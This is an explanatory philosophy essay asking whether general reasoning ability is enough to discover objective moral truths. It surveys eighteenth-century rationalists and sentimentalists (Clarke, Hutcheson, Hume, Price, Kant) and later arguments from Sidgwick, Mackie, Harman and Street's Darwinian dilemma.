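# Does discovering objective morality take more than general intelligence?

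## What the question asks and what could answer it

Moral epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how anyone could know that an act is right or wrong. People learn mathematics, chemistry and history with the same general abilities. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether these abilities would be enough for ethics, or whether a person or machine would first need something more, such as sympathy, a capacity to suffer or an interest in the matter.

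Suppose a reasoner can prove hard theorems, predict the effects of its actions and make good plans years ahead. It receives a complete description of a man tormenting a dog for fun, including the dog's injuries and nerve activity, the man's enjoyment and the neighbours' disgust. The description leaves out the word "cruel", because calling the act cruel already condemns it. What would the reasoner still need to learn that such cruelty is wrong?

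More skill at deduction would not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), crediting the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, explains that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises about what is, unless one of the premises is already a moral one. A perfect theorem-prover that starts from the facts about the dog will therefore never reach "this is wrong". Biology has a similar gap, so the gap alone does not show that the reasoner lacks a special moral faculty. *Moral Realism* points out that no collection of non-biological premises entails a biological conclusion either. Nobody supposes that biologists need a biological sense, because they can observe, propose explanations and revise them. The dispute is over whether a reasoner could get its moral premises in some equally ordinary way.

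General intelligence, or general problem-solving ability, is skill at learning, inference, prediction and planning that works across subjects. Extra structure is any concept, feeling, motive or learning bias that a reasoner must start with, beyond that ability, to find moral truth. Examples would be an inborn concept of fairness or a moral sense, meaning a supposed faculty of feeling or perception through which people notice right and wrong. Every learner has biases, and some of them are part of general intelligence. A preference for simple explanations is one of these, since it helps in physics and other subjects. A disposition to count a stranger's pain as heavily as one's own doesn't help in other subjects, so it is extra structure if moral discovery requires it.

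Objective morality consists of moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. If morality is objective, a crowd cannot make an act right by agreeing that it is, just as it cannot defuse a bomb by agreeing that the bomb is safe (a comparison adapted from Dancy (2011), *Moral realism*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates the idea with a diamond. It is objective that the diamond consists of carbon, since everybody could believe otherwise and be wrong, but not that it is worth $1,000, since it would be worth less if everybody thought so. An objective moral truth can still depend on a mind in some respects. The wrongness of tormenting a dog depends on the dog's pain, but if it is objective, it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the act. Moral realism is the view that there are such truths, although many philosophers use the term more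 loosely. For Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Realism, Moral*, a realist need only hold that judgements such as "cruelty is wrong" purport to report facts and that some of them are true.

### Understanding, discovering and caring

The reasoner could fail to understand morality, to discover it, or to care about it. Understanding is having moral concepts, for instance grasping that "wrong" means more than "against the local rules". Discovering is reaching correct moral judgements. Caring is being moved to seek moral truth or to follow it.

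A spectator at a sixteenth-century bear-baiting may understand what it is for an act to be wrong, argue ably about theft and perjury, and still believe that nothing done to a bear matters morally. If he is mistaken, he understands what wrongness is but has failed to discover that it applies to how bears are treated. His neighbour discovers that the baiting is wrong and explains why to anyone who asks, but he doesn't care and goes again.

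Some philosophers deny that the neighbour is possible. Judgement internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby motivated, or has a reason, to do it. The motivational form implies that the neighbour is either insincere or does not understand his own words. Opponents answer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, that a person might be so depressed, weak-willed or evil that a sincere judgement does not motivate her. The weaker form, on which the judgement only supplies a reason, allows for such a person, though it may imply that she is irrational. If motivation is part of judging, a reasoner without the right motives cannot judge that cruelty is wrong, and so cannot discover that it is.

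Research on empathy makes similar distinctions. *From ape empathy to human morality?* reports that the philosopher Jesse Prinz asks separately whether moral judgement, moral development and moral motivation require empathy. He answers no each time, though he allows that other emotions may play a role. Development is worth treating separately because a child might need a feeling to acquire moral concepts, even if an adult no longer needs that feeling to use them.

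### Four answers

The simplest answer is that general intelligence is enough. The eighteenth-century rationalists who held that reason alone perceives right and wrong fit this view, as does anyone who expects scientific methods to settle ethical questions. If this is right, capable reasoners get ethics wrong for the same reasons people get hard science wrong: they have too little evidence, too little time, or an interest that distorts their judgment.

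Others think that discovering morality itself takes more than general intelligence. The reasoner with the file on the dog might predict very accurately what people will call wrong but be unable to tell whether they are right, because it lacks the sympathy or experience of pain that would show it why the injuries matter.

A third group holds that the only extra structure needed is caring about morality. On this view, a reasoner can work out that cruelty is wrong and still be cruel. This is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake). But caring also includes the motive to inquire, so a reasoner with no interest in ethics may never gain moral knowledge, even if it has all the ability it needs.

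The remaining answer is that there is no objective morality to discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on anti-realism distinguishes three versions of this view. Noncognitivists hold that moral judgements do not aim at truth. For A. J. Ayer, "stealing money is wrong" expresses disapproval, much as a horrified tone of voice would. Error theorists hold that moral judgements aim at truth but are never true, which is how an atheist sees religious claims. Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts but think they depend on minds, as a diamond's price does.

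Everyone who gives one of the other answers assumes that there are moral facts to discover. This assumption matters most when a reasoner finds none. Suppose that an able inquirer without feelings studies the world for a century and reports that there are no moral facts. The inquirer may have lacked some structure beyond general intelligence that discovery requires, or it may be right, and its performance alone cannot show which. Even if moral facts exist, a better-equipped inquirer might not find them, because objective facts are those that everyone could be mistaken about.

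### Which kind of fact

How much a reasoner needs depends heavily on what moral facts are like. If they are natural facts, they fit into the world that science describes. Goodness might be, for example, whatever promotes well-being. G. E. Moore objected in 1903 that we can know a thing has any given natural property and still sensibly ask whether it is good, whereas nobody who knows what a triangle is can wonder whether it has three sides. Many philosophers now reply that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, even though it was. People learned that it was by investigation, not from the meanings of the words.

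That reply favours general ability, but it leaves open where the reasoner gets its starting data. Chemists who investigated water had samples of it. The corresponding samples in ethics are judgements about particular cases, which inquirers provisionally accept, try to explain by general principles, and give up if no good principle fits. Some realists argue that science proceeds by the same steps. A reasoner that can take its first judgements from people may need only skill at theorising, but if it must produce its own, whatever produces them may count as extra structure. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons dispute the comparison with water, arguing that the thought experiments which tie "water" to H2O fail to tie "good" to any natural property in the same way.

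Moore concluded that moral facts are non-natural, beyond the reach of scientific method. On such views, people often know moral truths a priori, that is, by reflection and without appeal to experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology*, some philosophers hold that analysis reveals the basic moral principle, and that everyday moral judgments follow from it together with empirical facts. A reasoner that proves theorems seems well suited to this. But the most plausibly self-evident principles, such as that one ought to treat people with respect, are too unspecific to settle much, and defenders of non-natural facts need to explain how anyone learns them. If they appeal to intuition, it matters whether they mean the insight also used in logic or one reserved for ethics, because only the second would be something beyond general intelligence.

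Constructivists instead hold that moral truths are the requirements of a certain point of view, such as that of a fully rational agent. If being an agent of any kind carries moral requirements, a good planner is already subject to them and could find them by examining its own commitments. Ignoring them would be a failure of rationality, so discovering them would nearly amount to caring about them. Other constructivists prefer the viewpoint of an impartial spectator, and if that spectator needs human sympathies to reach a verdict, discovering moral truths again requires extra structure. Several leading realists, including Derek Parfit, object that constructivists change the subject by making morality depend on us. Under the definition of objective morality above, a requirement would still qualify if it binds every possible agent, whatever that agent wants, but not if it rests on commitments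 only some agents have.

### Four kinds of evidence

No study of how people make moral judgements can by itself establish which judgements are correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes this as a standard objection to drawing ethical conclusions from psychology. Four main kinds of evidence can still bear on what a reasoner needs to discover moral truths.

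A dissociation is a case in which one ability is intact and another is impaired, which researchers take as evidence that the two rest on different mechanisms. A double dissociation adds a second case with the opposite pattern. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* repeats the textbook example, in which damage to Broca's area of the brain impairs the production of speech and damage to Wernicke's area impairs its comprehension. By the same logic, finding a person who reasons well about everything except right and wrong would suggest that human moral judgement needs more than general ability.

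Double dissociations are weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than they seem. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a neural network with a single mechanism that still produced apparent double dissociations, as the expected extremes of a bell curve of performance. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater also denies that double dissociations reveal separate modules, though he adds that even a single dissociation can count heavily against a theory that can't reproduce it. Eggers (2022) argues in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement* that studies of morality face a further problem, because researchers often record what patients do or decide when the question is what they judge. Bad conduct is poor evidence of bad moral judgement unless moral judgements always override other motives.

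Child development offers a second kind of evidence. If children acquire moral rules by domain-general learning, which uses mechanisms not specific to any one subject, that favours the view that general ability is enough. If they have expectations about harm or fairness that their experience cannot explain, that favours extra structure. However, learning a community's morality is not the same as discovering what is right, since a child in a slaveholding household may learn by the same process that slavery is acceptable. Children who learn without the feelings in question are also hard to find. Those with developmental disorders come closest, but *Commentary on Thomas* warns against applying the logic of double dissociation to them uncritically.

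Patients and children are also all human, and a mechanism that humans use need not be one that every reasoner needs. Many children learn to count on their fingers, but arithmetic doesn't require fingers. The neurophilosopher Adina Roskies makes this point about motivation. She argues that in human brains the areas active in moral judgement normally send signals to those that produce feeling, but that this link is causal and could have been different. *Internalism and modal strength*, a commentary on Prinz, defends a stronger reading of the human evidence, that emotion is an essential component of the natural phenomenon called moral judgement. Even if that is right, an emotionless reasoner might have some other state that represents the same moral truths, and for discovery it hardly matters whether that state counts as "moral judgement".

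Eggers gives a good example of how a feeling could be useful without being a moral sense. To apply rules against harm, a person must know what hurts. Someone with severe emotional impairments might not know this and so misapply the rules, as a rationalist would expect. A reasoner that learned what hurts in another way could apply the rules without the feeling.

Convergence is the third kind of evidence. If reasoners with different starting points arrive at the same moral conclusions, one explanation is that they have found the same truths. The strength of this evidence depends almost entirely on how independent the reasoners are. Suppose that ten people each have a 70 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no moral question correctly, whichever answer is true, and that an onlooker starts out undecided. If all ten work independently and say yes, the odds in favour of yes are (0.7/0.3) to the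 tenth power, or roughly 4,800 to 1. If nine copied the tenth, the odds are 0.7/0.3, a little better than 2 to 1.

Human agreement lies somewhere in between, perhaps nearer the low end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* cites considerable evidence that people everywhere share a small number of core values, including benevolence, fairness and loyalty. But people also share an evolutionary history, which might explain the agreement whether or not the values are correct. Agreement from a machine that learned its ethics from human writing would add little evidence, since its views would be closer to a copy of ours than to an independent source. Agreement from beings with a wholly separate origin would be better evidence, although they might settle on fairness merely because creatures that live together benefit from it. Failure to converge is no more decisive. People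 who disagree about capital punishment may disagree about its effects or be influenced by fear or vengeance, and some moral facts may be very complicated.

The last kind of evidence concerns where moral beliefs come from. A debunking argument concludes that a belief is unjustified because its cause had nothing to do with its truth. In the best-known version, the "Darwinian dilemma", the philosopher Sharon Street argues that if natural selection shaped human moral beliefs to promote survival and reproduction, then either it is a remarkable coincidence that they match the moral truth, or there is no independent truth for them to match. Extra structure such as sympathy faces the same problem, because sympathy may well be what leads humans to condemn cruelty, and yet have evolved because it helped them raise children and keep allies. In that case, it explains their belief without being a way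 of detecting moral truth.

A belief's evolutionary origin does not make it false, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two realist replies to the evolutionary challenge. David Enoch argues that selection favoured cooperation and social bonds, so if these really are valuable, the match between our moral beliefs and the moral truth is no coincidence. This vindicates sympathy only for someone who already accepts the moral premise that cooperation is valuable. Others observe that evolution also shaped the broad cognitive dispositions people use for abstract physics and mathematics, yet nobody distrusts those subjects for that reason. This second reply supports general ability more than a moral sense, because it defends dispositions that people use for every subject.

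## The eighteenth-century dispute over reason and moral sense

In eighteenth-century Britain, rationalists held that people tell right from wrong by reason, and sentimentalists held that they do it by feeling. A good test of both views is to imagine a being that reasons perfectly and knows every non-moral fact but has no moral feelings, so kindness doesn't please it and cruelty doesn't disturb it. Would it know that cruelty is wrong, and if so, would it care?

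### Clarke's comparison with number

Samuel Clarke, an English clergyman and a friend of Isaac Newton, was committed to answering yes to both questions. The lectures in which he set out his view helped make him one of the best-known philosophers in England, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Clarke*. The relevant part, published in 1706 and online as CCEL's *Proposition I*, argues that the relations among people and things make some conduct fit and other conduct unfit. If an innocent man's life is in your power, it is fitter to save him than to let him die, even if you never promised him anything. Clarke thinks this is as evident as the fact that one number is greater than another. He adds that such relations appear as they really are "to the understandings of all intelligent beings", except those whose understandings are very imperfect or depraved.

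Clarke holds that nobody who understands an obvious truth of theory can help believing it, but that a man who sees what is right can still refuse to do it. He refuses only because self-interest or passion has corrupted his will. A being with no passions would therefore always do what it saw to be fit, and Clarke believes that God does this.

Most of Clarke's evidence comes from people. He says that readers of history admire the just and detest traitors who died centuries ago, and that a robber would rather get the same profit without committing murder, even if he were sure of going unpunished. But the readers and the robber have human feelings as well as reason, so neither example shows which of the two produces the response. Clarke also cites Plato's story of an untaught young man who, under questioning, gives true answers about geometry and, Clarke adds in brackets, about right and wrong.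 In Plato's *Meno*, the boy answers questions only about squares.

Clarke said that a nation of rational and considerate people whose moral notions were directly contrary to his would be "a weighty objection" to his view. He did not count a nation's ignorance of morality against it, because whole nations are also ignorant of geometry and would accept it once someone explained it. A being that reasoned perfectly and disagreed with him would be a stronger objection than a nation of rational people who did.

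### Hutcheson's two kinds of reason

Francis Hutcheson, an Irish-born philosopher who later taught at Glasgow, held that people have a moral sense, through which they feel a distinctive pleasure when they observe benevolence, much as they do when they see something beautiful. In 1725 the clergyman Gilbert Burnet, writing as "Philaretus", objected in the *London Journal*, and Hutcheson replied there. *Letters between the late Mr. Gilbert Burnet, and Mr. Hutchinson* (1735) contains their exchange on what its full title calls "the true foundation of virtue".

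Burnet agreed that virtue pleases people, but pointed out that a pleasure can mislead. He argued that before relying on it, a person needs to know that it is reasonable to be pleased, and only reason can establish that. Hutcheson later answered that calling the moral sense morally good or bad makes no more sense than calling the sense of taste sweet or bitter. This doesn't fully meet the objection. A doctor may well ask whether a feverish patient's palate is accurate, and if morality is objective, Burnet can ask the same about the moral sense.

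In *Illustrations on the Moral Sense*, part of *An Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections* (1728), Hutcheson distinguishes exciting reasons, truths that move someone to act, from justifying reasons, truths that lead someone to approve of an act. For a lover of luxury, the exciting reason to pursue wealth is that it buys pleasure. A justifying reason for risking one's life in a just war is that fighting in it protects one's countrymen.

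According to Hutcheson, a lover of luxury can explain that he wants wealth because it buys pleasure, but he can't point to a further truth to explain why he wants pleasure. If he wanted each thing only for the sake of another, his reasons would go on without end and he would have no ultimate goal. He must therefore want something for itself, and Hutcheson held that an instinct or affection makes him want it. He may know that he has this instinct, but knowing this isn't what moves him. Similarly, rhubarb strengthens the stomach, but the truth that it does so has no such effect.

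A rationalist might reply that the happiness of a hundred people is a greater sum than the happiness of one, so any reasonable being must prefer it. Hutcheson answers that a hundred stones are also more than one, but this gives nobody a motive to pile them up unless he wants a heap. The being with perfect reason could add up happiness without error and be indifferent to the total. But this argument concerns only what the being cares about. A man who doesn't want a heap can still count the stones. Likewise, for all the argument shows, a being without benevolence could know that it ought to help the hundred.

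Hutcheson's chain of justifying reasons does concern discovery. We approve of risking one's life in a just war because it protects the public. We approve of protecting the public perhaps because God intends people to be happy, and we approve of doing what God intends because he is our benefactor. Hutcheson says that to explain why we approve of going along with a benefactor, we have to appeal to a moral sense. He is right that justification must stop somewhere, but he hasn't shown that it stops in a feeling. Proofs in geometry also stop somewhere, and geometers don't conclude from this that the proofs rest on a feeling.

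His objection to Clarke's word "fit" is stronger. A means can be fit for an end, as a key is fit for a lock, but an ultimate end isn't a means to anything, so it is hard to see what it could be fit for. If Clarke only means that the end is right, his explanation of rightness is circular, and his perfect reasoner still has to learn which ends are right.

### Hume's argument that reason cannot motivate

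In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume drew a conclusion about moral knowledge from a claim about motivation. He argued that because morals "excite passions, and produce or prevent actions", and reason alone can do neither, the rules of morality "are not conclusions of our reason".

Hume had defended the second premise earlier in the *Treatise*. Reasoning either compares ideas, as in arithmetic, or traces causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he owes, and the arithmetic alone would not move him. Knowing that fire burns keeps a man's hand out of it only if he dislikes being burned. If reason cannot produce a motive, it cannot oppose one either, which is why he calls it the slave of the passions.

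Rationalists can object that this survey, which finds that truths of arithmetic and truths about causes don't move anyone who has no relevant desire, omits truths about what someone ought to do. They think such truths exist, that reason discovers them, and that they are the ones that move people.

Even if Hume's second premise is true, his conclusion follows only if moral judgements motivate by themselves. Reason can discover that it is raining, and this belief affects what people do because they want to stay dry. Moral beliefs might work in the same way, through a desire to do what is right. Hume's evidence is that "men are often govern'd by their duties", which is what one would expect if most people have that desire. To rule out this possibility, he needs the motivational form of judgement internalism, the view that motivation is part of making a moral judgement. Without it, the argument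 shows only that a perfect reasoner might not care about doing what is right.

Hume draws the distinction: "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." He uses it against philosophers like Clarke, who believe that the same moral laws bind every rational mind. Hume argues that they would have to show both that the moral relations exist and that perceiving them influences every well-disposed will, however different from ours. But people learn what causes what only from experience, and nobody has experience of all possible minds. This is a good objection to Clarke's view that a perfect reasoner would care about the moral laws, but not to his view that the reasoner would know them.

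Hume also argues that passions and actions are "original facts and realities", neither true nor false, and so cannot agree or conflict with reason, which is concerned with truth and falsehood. A pebble isn't true or false either, yet we can use reason to discover that it is granite. Similarly, an act of cruelty cannot be true or false, but the judgement that it is wrong might be true, and we might discover this by reason.

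Scholars disagree about what Hume meant by calling reason inactive. On a common reading, he held that no belief motivates without a separate desire. Rachel Cohon argues in *Hume's Morality* (2008) that his claim is about the process of reasoning, and that he allowed some beliefs, such as the belief that a pleasure is available, to produce new desires. Hume gives this reading some support when he says that reason can excite a passion by informing us of a suitable object for it. But information can excite only passions that a creature is able to have, so even on Cohon's reading, a being incapable of sympathy would not become sympathetic by learning who is in pain.

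### The oak and the sapling

Hume's other main argument is that if reason alone discovers vice, then vice must be either a relation that reason can demonstrate or a matter of fact that it can infer. He recognises four demonstrable relations: resemblance, contrariety, degrees in quality, and proportions in quantity and number. All four also hold between lifeless objects, so if vice consisted in any of them, lifeless objects could be vicious.

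Hume illustrates this with the murder of a parent, which everyone condemns. He compares it to an oak that drops a seed, which grows into a sapling that eventually overtops the oak and destroys it. The oak caused the sapling to exist and the sapling caused the oak to die, just as a parent gives life to a child who then kills the parent. Yet nobody thinks the sapling wicked. Since the relations are the same in both cases but only the murder is wrong, Hume concludes that the wrongness cannot consist in the relations, and that people do not discover it by comparing them.

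Hume anticipates the objection that the child chose to kill its parent, while the sapling did not choose to destroy the parent oak. He replies that the choice is only the cause of the murder, as the laws of matter are the cause of the oak's destruction, and that a different cause doesn't change the resulting relations. This is the weakest step in his argument. The child knows that its victim is its parent, remembers being fed and cared for, and could have held back. Betraying someone's trust is a relation that a sapling cannot have to an oak, so a being with perfect reason could easily tell the two cases apart.

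Hume would answer that betrayal isn't on his list of relations, and he challenges his opponents to "point out to me this new relation". They can point to a difference between the child and the sapling, but they find it harder to show how we can reason from that difference to the judgement that the murder is wrong. The example refutes the view that wrongness is simply a pattern of causes and effects, but not the view that we can also see by reason that some relations between people make an act wrong.

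Hume also argues that vice is not a matter of fact to be found in the act itself. He asks the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side. The reader will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but, he writes, "The vice entirely escapes you, as long as you consider the object." You find it only when you look into yourself and notice a feeling of disapproval. He compares vice and virtue to colours and sounds, which the science of his day treated as perceptions in the mind rather than qualities of objects.

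An unfeeling reasoner could still discover a good deal about vice on Hume's account. If calling murder vicious means reporting how it makes people feel, the reasoner can learn that murder is vicious by studying people, just as a colour-blind physicist can use an instrument to find out which surfaces others see as red. It could even correct for bias, since Hume counts only the feelings people have when they consider a character "without reference to our particular interest". It would never feel the disapproval itself, and it would need creatures with feelings to study, but it could know which acts were vicious in Hume's sense as well as anyone. However, vice in this sense depends on how people are disposed to feel, so the reasoner would not have learned an objective moral truth. If morality is objective, Hume needs a further argument that feelings are a way of detecting it, and he doesn't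 offer one.

### Price's reply: the understanding as a source of ideas

In his *Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* (1758; extracts published by Lander University), the Welsh minister and mathematician Richard Price agrees with Hutcheson that justification has to stop somewhere. Some actions, he writes, are "ultimately approved, and for justifying which no reason can be assigned". He also agrees that people must perceive the rightness of these actions immediately, but he thinks they perceive it with the understanding rather than a moral sense.

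Price begins with ideas that have nothing to do with morality. The eye cannot judge harmony and the ear cannot judge colour, yet people notice that a colour and a sound are two different things. Neither sense could notice this, so the ideas of number and difference must have another source. Nobody has ever seen a body free from gravity and every other force, yet people understand Newton's law that such a body would keep its state of rest or motion. He concludes that the understanding "is a spring of new ideas" and does more than combine what the senses supply.

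He argues that right and wrong are also ideas of this kind. They are simple, as anyone can confirm by trying to define them without using synonyms. When people judge that gratitude is right, they take themselves to perceive something true about gratitude, as they do when they judge two lines equal. They usually feel pleasure too, but the pleasure is an effect of the perception, like the pleasure of discovering a mathematical truth.

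Hume would say that we can't have an idea of rightness that doesn't come from sensation or feeling, because every idea is a copy of one or the other. "I do not at all care what follows from Mr. Hume's assertion," Price writes, because he thinks it has no proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Price* (2019) calls his main strategy "companions in guilt". Price argues that anyone who rejects the idea of rightness because it comes from no sensation must also give up or explain away the ideas of cause, substance, identity and infinity. This argument works well against people who accept those ideas without question, but less well against Hume, who had already argued that the idea of a necessary connection between cause and effect comes from a habit of the mind.

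Price also attacks Hume's comparison with colour. He says a coloured body is as absurd as a square sound, since colours are sensations and bodies don't have sensations, whereas there is nothing absurd about a right action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this seems to beg the question, because if rightness were a feeling, it would be just as absurd to attribute it to an action.

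His objection to an implanted moral sense is stronger, at least for anyone who believes morality is objective. He objected that if our feelings had been different, our moral sense would have been different too, and no better or worse. Readers of the time already believed in God, a being with perfect reason and quite possibly no human feelings. Hume had accepted in a 1740 letter to Hutcheson that there was no reason to suppose God shares our moral sentiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Price thought sentimentalism would make God wholly indifferent to right and wrong, since God would know that actions had neither quality in themselves and would lack the feelings that lead people to distinguish them. That conclusion was plainly unacceptable to a minister, but this doesn't show that sentimentalism is false.

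Price agrees with Hutcheson that chains of exciting reasons end in a desire, but he denies that this desire must come from an instinct that might have been otherwise. He argues that every being that perceives some ends must desire them, so the desire for those ends comes from understanding. He says the same of duty: "An affection or inclination to rectitude cannot be separated from the view of it." In his view, a rational being may still fail to do its duty through weakness or a competing passion, but it cannot be completely unmoved by it.

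Price comes close to describing the imagined reasoner when he asks whether "a Being purely intelligent", with happiness within its reach, would not approve of securing that happiness for itself. The example doesn't help him much, because a being that can be happy has something to gain and so is not purely intelligent. Looking after one's own happiness is also just prudence, which even a selfish man approves of. Price also claims that nobody can imagine a rational agent with no moral judgement at all, but the agent he describes acts "from blind propensions", without any thoughts about its own conduct. A chess player thinks hard about which moves are better without thinking that any of them is a duty. An agent that planned its whole life that way would not be acting blindly, but it would still make no moral judgements.

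### Is Price's "understanding" a special faculty?

Hutcheson could reasonably suspect that the understanding, as Price describes it, is just the moral sense under another name. With either faculty, we perceive right and wrong immediately and can give no further reason for what we perceive.

Price's best answer is that people use the understanding for everything, and recent interpreters support him. Bengson and colleagues (2022), cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explain his intuitions as conscious, non-sensory states that present something to the mind as true and reveal the natures of things in mathematics, metaphysics and ethics. According to Ralph Wedgwood (2024), Price held that an act is right or wrong because of the nature of that type of act, and that people disagree about hard cases because they cannot fully grasp a complicated nature. If so, moral insight is one use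 of a general ability to grasp what things are, and a better mind would have more of it.

Price holds that right and wrong are simple ideas, which cannot be built out of others. A mind could therefore apparently have the ideas of number, cause and equality and still lack the idea of right. Price treats the understanding as a general ability that produces all four, but he gives no good reason to think that every mind with that ability would have moral ideas. He assumes they would because the people he knows do. If some of these minds would lack the idea of right, then having it takes more than general intelligence, even though the idea isn't a feeling. Henry Sidgwick later tried to state the self-evident principles of ethics as axioms, and J. L. Mackie objected that we would need a special faculty to know such things.

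### Kant's law for all rational beings

Immanuel Kant agreed with Price that morality cannot depend on human nature. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he says that the command not to lie holds for all rational beings, not only for humans. He rejects moral feeling as a basis for such commands because feelings vary from person to person and so cannot supply a uniform standard.

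Kant's alternative is a test. Suppose a man wants to borrow money and intends to promise, falsely, that he will repay it. He should ask whether he could will that everyone in his position did the same. If they did, nobody would believe such promises, and he could not get the money by making one. His plan only works if others don't follow it, so it is wrong. The being with perfect reason could carry out this test without feeling anything. Philosophers still dispute whether the test gives the right answers in general. Even if it does, a reasoner could grant that its plan would fail if everyone adopted it, note that not everyone will, and go ahead. It would have run the test correctly without seeing that the result bears on what it ought to do. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant says that our awareness of the moral law is a "fact of reason", which we cannot derive from anything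 more basic, and this leaves him in much the same position as Price.

Kant's account of motivation does give feeling a role. When people recognise the moral law, it humbles their self-conceit, and they feel respect for it. Kant insists that reason produces this feeling, so respect is a result of recognising the law and not a means of discovering it. Interpreters disagree about what the feeling then does. Andrews Reath holds that the recognition itself moves the will, while Richard McCarty thinks that the feeling supplies the force. The dispute matters less for a being without feelings, which, like Clarke's God, would simply do what is right. Kant says that such a being could not feel respect but would not need to, because it would have no inclinations for the law to overcome.

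This conclusion depends on what "perfect reason" includes. In a footnote to *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant imagines the most rational being in the world with motives that all come from its inclinations. It could work out how to satisfy them as fully as possible, and the best means of doing so, without even suspecting that a moral law exists. If the law were not given within us, he adds, no amount of clever reasoning would let us discover it. Kant therefore held that reason is enough for morality, but not that skill at inference and planning is.

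## Moral axioms and the comparison with mathematics

For both Price and Kant, reason starts from something it cannot prove, as geometry starts from its postulates. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought ethics could begin the same way. If he was right, and if people grasp moral axioms with the same ability they use for mathematics, a good enough mathematician already has the ability to discover morality.

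### Sidgwick's axioms and tests

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick offers axioms of justice, prudence and benevolence. His axiom of justice is that an act cannot be right for one person and wrong for another merely because they are different people. A landlord who thinks his tenants must give him notice, but he need not give them any, has to point to a relevant difference between his position and theirs. The axiom of prudence is that no moment of a person's life matters more than another just because it comes sooner. A toothache next year is as bad as an equal toothache today, although it may be less certain to happen.

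Sidgwick derives a principle of benevolence from two further claims, which Davies (2015) quotes in an unpublished draft. One is that nobody's good is more important than anyone else's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". The other is that a rational being must aim at the good generally, not just at part of it. Sidgwick infers that each of us ought to regard another person's good as much as our own, unless the other person's good is smaller or we are less sure of knowing or achieving it.

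Sidgwick wrote that he seemed to perceive such principles as clearly as any axiom in arithmetic or geometry. But people can feel certain of things that turn out to be false, so he set four tests. The principle's terms must be clear and precise. Careful reflection must confirm that it is self-evident, and not merely familiar or backed by authority. It must be consistent with the other axioms, and competent judges must agree on it. "Keep your promises" seems to pass until someone asks about a promise obtained by fraud, or one that would now harm the person who received it. Each exception makes the rule more precise, but fewer people agree with the result.

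Sidgwick could not make his own system consistent. He found it just as evident that a person may reasonably put his own good first, which conflicts with benevolence whenever helping others would leave him worse off. The axiom of prudence does not settle this, because it covers only how he should weigh the parts of his own life, not how he should weigh his life against other people's. Sidgwick called the conflict the dualism of practical reason and never resolved it.

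A reasoner without feelings could apply all four tests, which resemble the checks a mathematician might make on a proposed axiom. But the tests can only reject candidates, so a reasoner would have nothing to test if no moral principle seemed evident to it.

### Mackie's special faculty

J. L. Mackie, an error theorist, argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that objective values would be unlike anything else in the universe, and that people would need a special faculty of moral perception or intuition to know about them, quite different from their ways of knowing everything else. We can see that a dog is limping because light from the dog reaches our eyes, but wrongness reflects no light and no instrument detects it.

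Defenders of moral axioms reply that if moral knowledge needs a special faculty, so does knowledge of mathematics and logic. People know that seven is prime, for example, even though numbers, like moral properties, reflect no light. Mackie knew this reply from Price and took it seriously. He answered that empiricists should try to explain ideas such as number and necessity without any special insight, and that if they fail, they should be as suspicious of those ideas as of moral ones.

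The reply falls short of what its defenders need, because mathematical and moral knowledge could both be puzzling and still come from different abilities. For centuries nobody could explain how bats avoid obstacles in the dark or how pigeons find their way home, but it didn't follow that both animals use the same sense. Mathematics also has support that ethics seems to lack. Physicists can hardly state their theories without mathematics, so the success of physics counts in its favour. Gilbert Harman pointed out in *The Nature of Morality* (1977) that moral facts don't seem to help explain observations in this way. If a passer-by sees boys set fire to a cat and judges that it is wrong, her psychology and upbringing explain her judgement whether or not the judgement is true.

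### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Evolution offers a more general explanation of the same kind. Darwin suggested that if people had evolved to live like hive bees, mothers would think they ought to kill their fertile daughters. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, builds this sort of thought into her dilemma for realists, which has six steps:

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what human beings value.
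2. According to realism, some truths about value do not depend on what anyone values.
3. Either the influence of natural selection bears no relation to these truths, or natural selection favoured ancestors who could grasp them.
4. If there is no relation, then most of our value judgements are probably mistaken, unless an enormous coincidence has occurred.
5. If natural selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truths, that should be the best scientific explanation of our judgements, and it is not.
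6. Realists must therefore accept either general scepticism about values or a bad scientific theory.

Street recommends giving up realism instead. Her evidence for the influence of natural selection is that people in many cultures judge that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that a favour deserves a return. The opposite judgements are logically possible, but they would have been disastrous for our ancestors, and hardly anyone makes them. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull towards helping those that have groomed them. She thinks natural selection shaped unreflective tendencies like these, which then shaped the judgements people put into words.

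If evolution's influence on our value judgements has nothing to do with the truth, Street says, relying on it is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. A realist might answer that people can correct for this influence by reasoning. Street replies that people reasoning about values always use some of their value judgements to assess others. If evolution has distorted all of them, people are "sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools", because the judgements they use to make corrections are distorted too.

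This reply challenges the view that general intelligence is enough to discover objective morality. A brilliant reasoner would sort through moral axioms more thoroughly than we do and find every contradiction, but its way of telling true axioms from false ones would be no more reliable than ours. It might therefore end up with a perfectly consistent version of whatever moral beliefs it started with.

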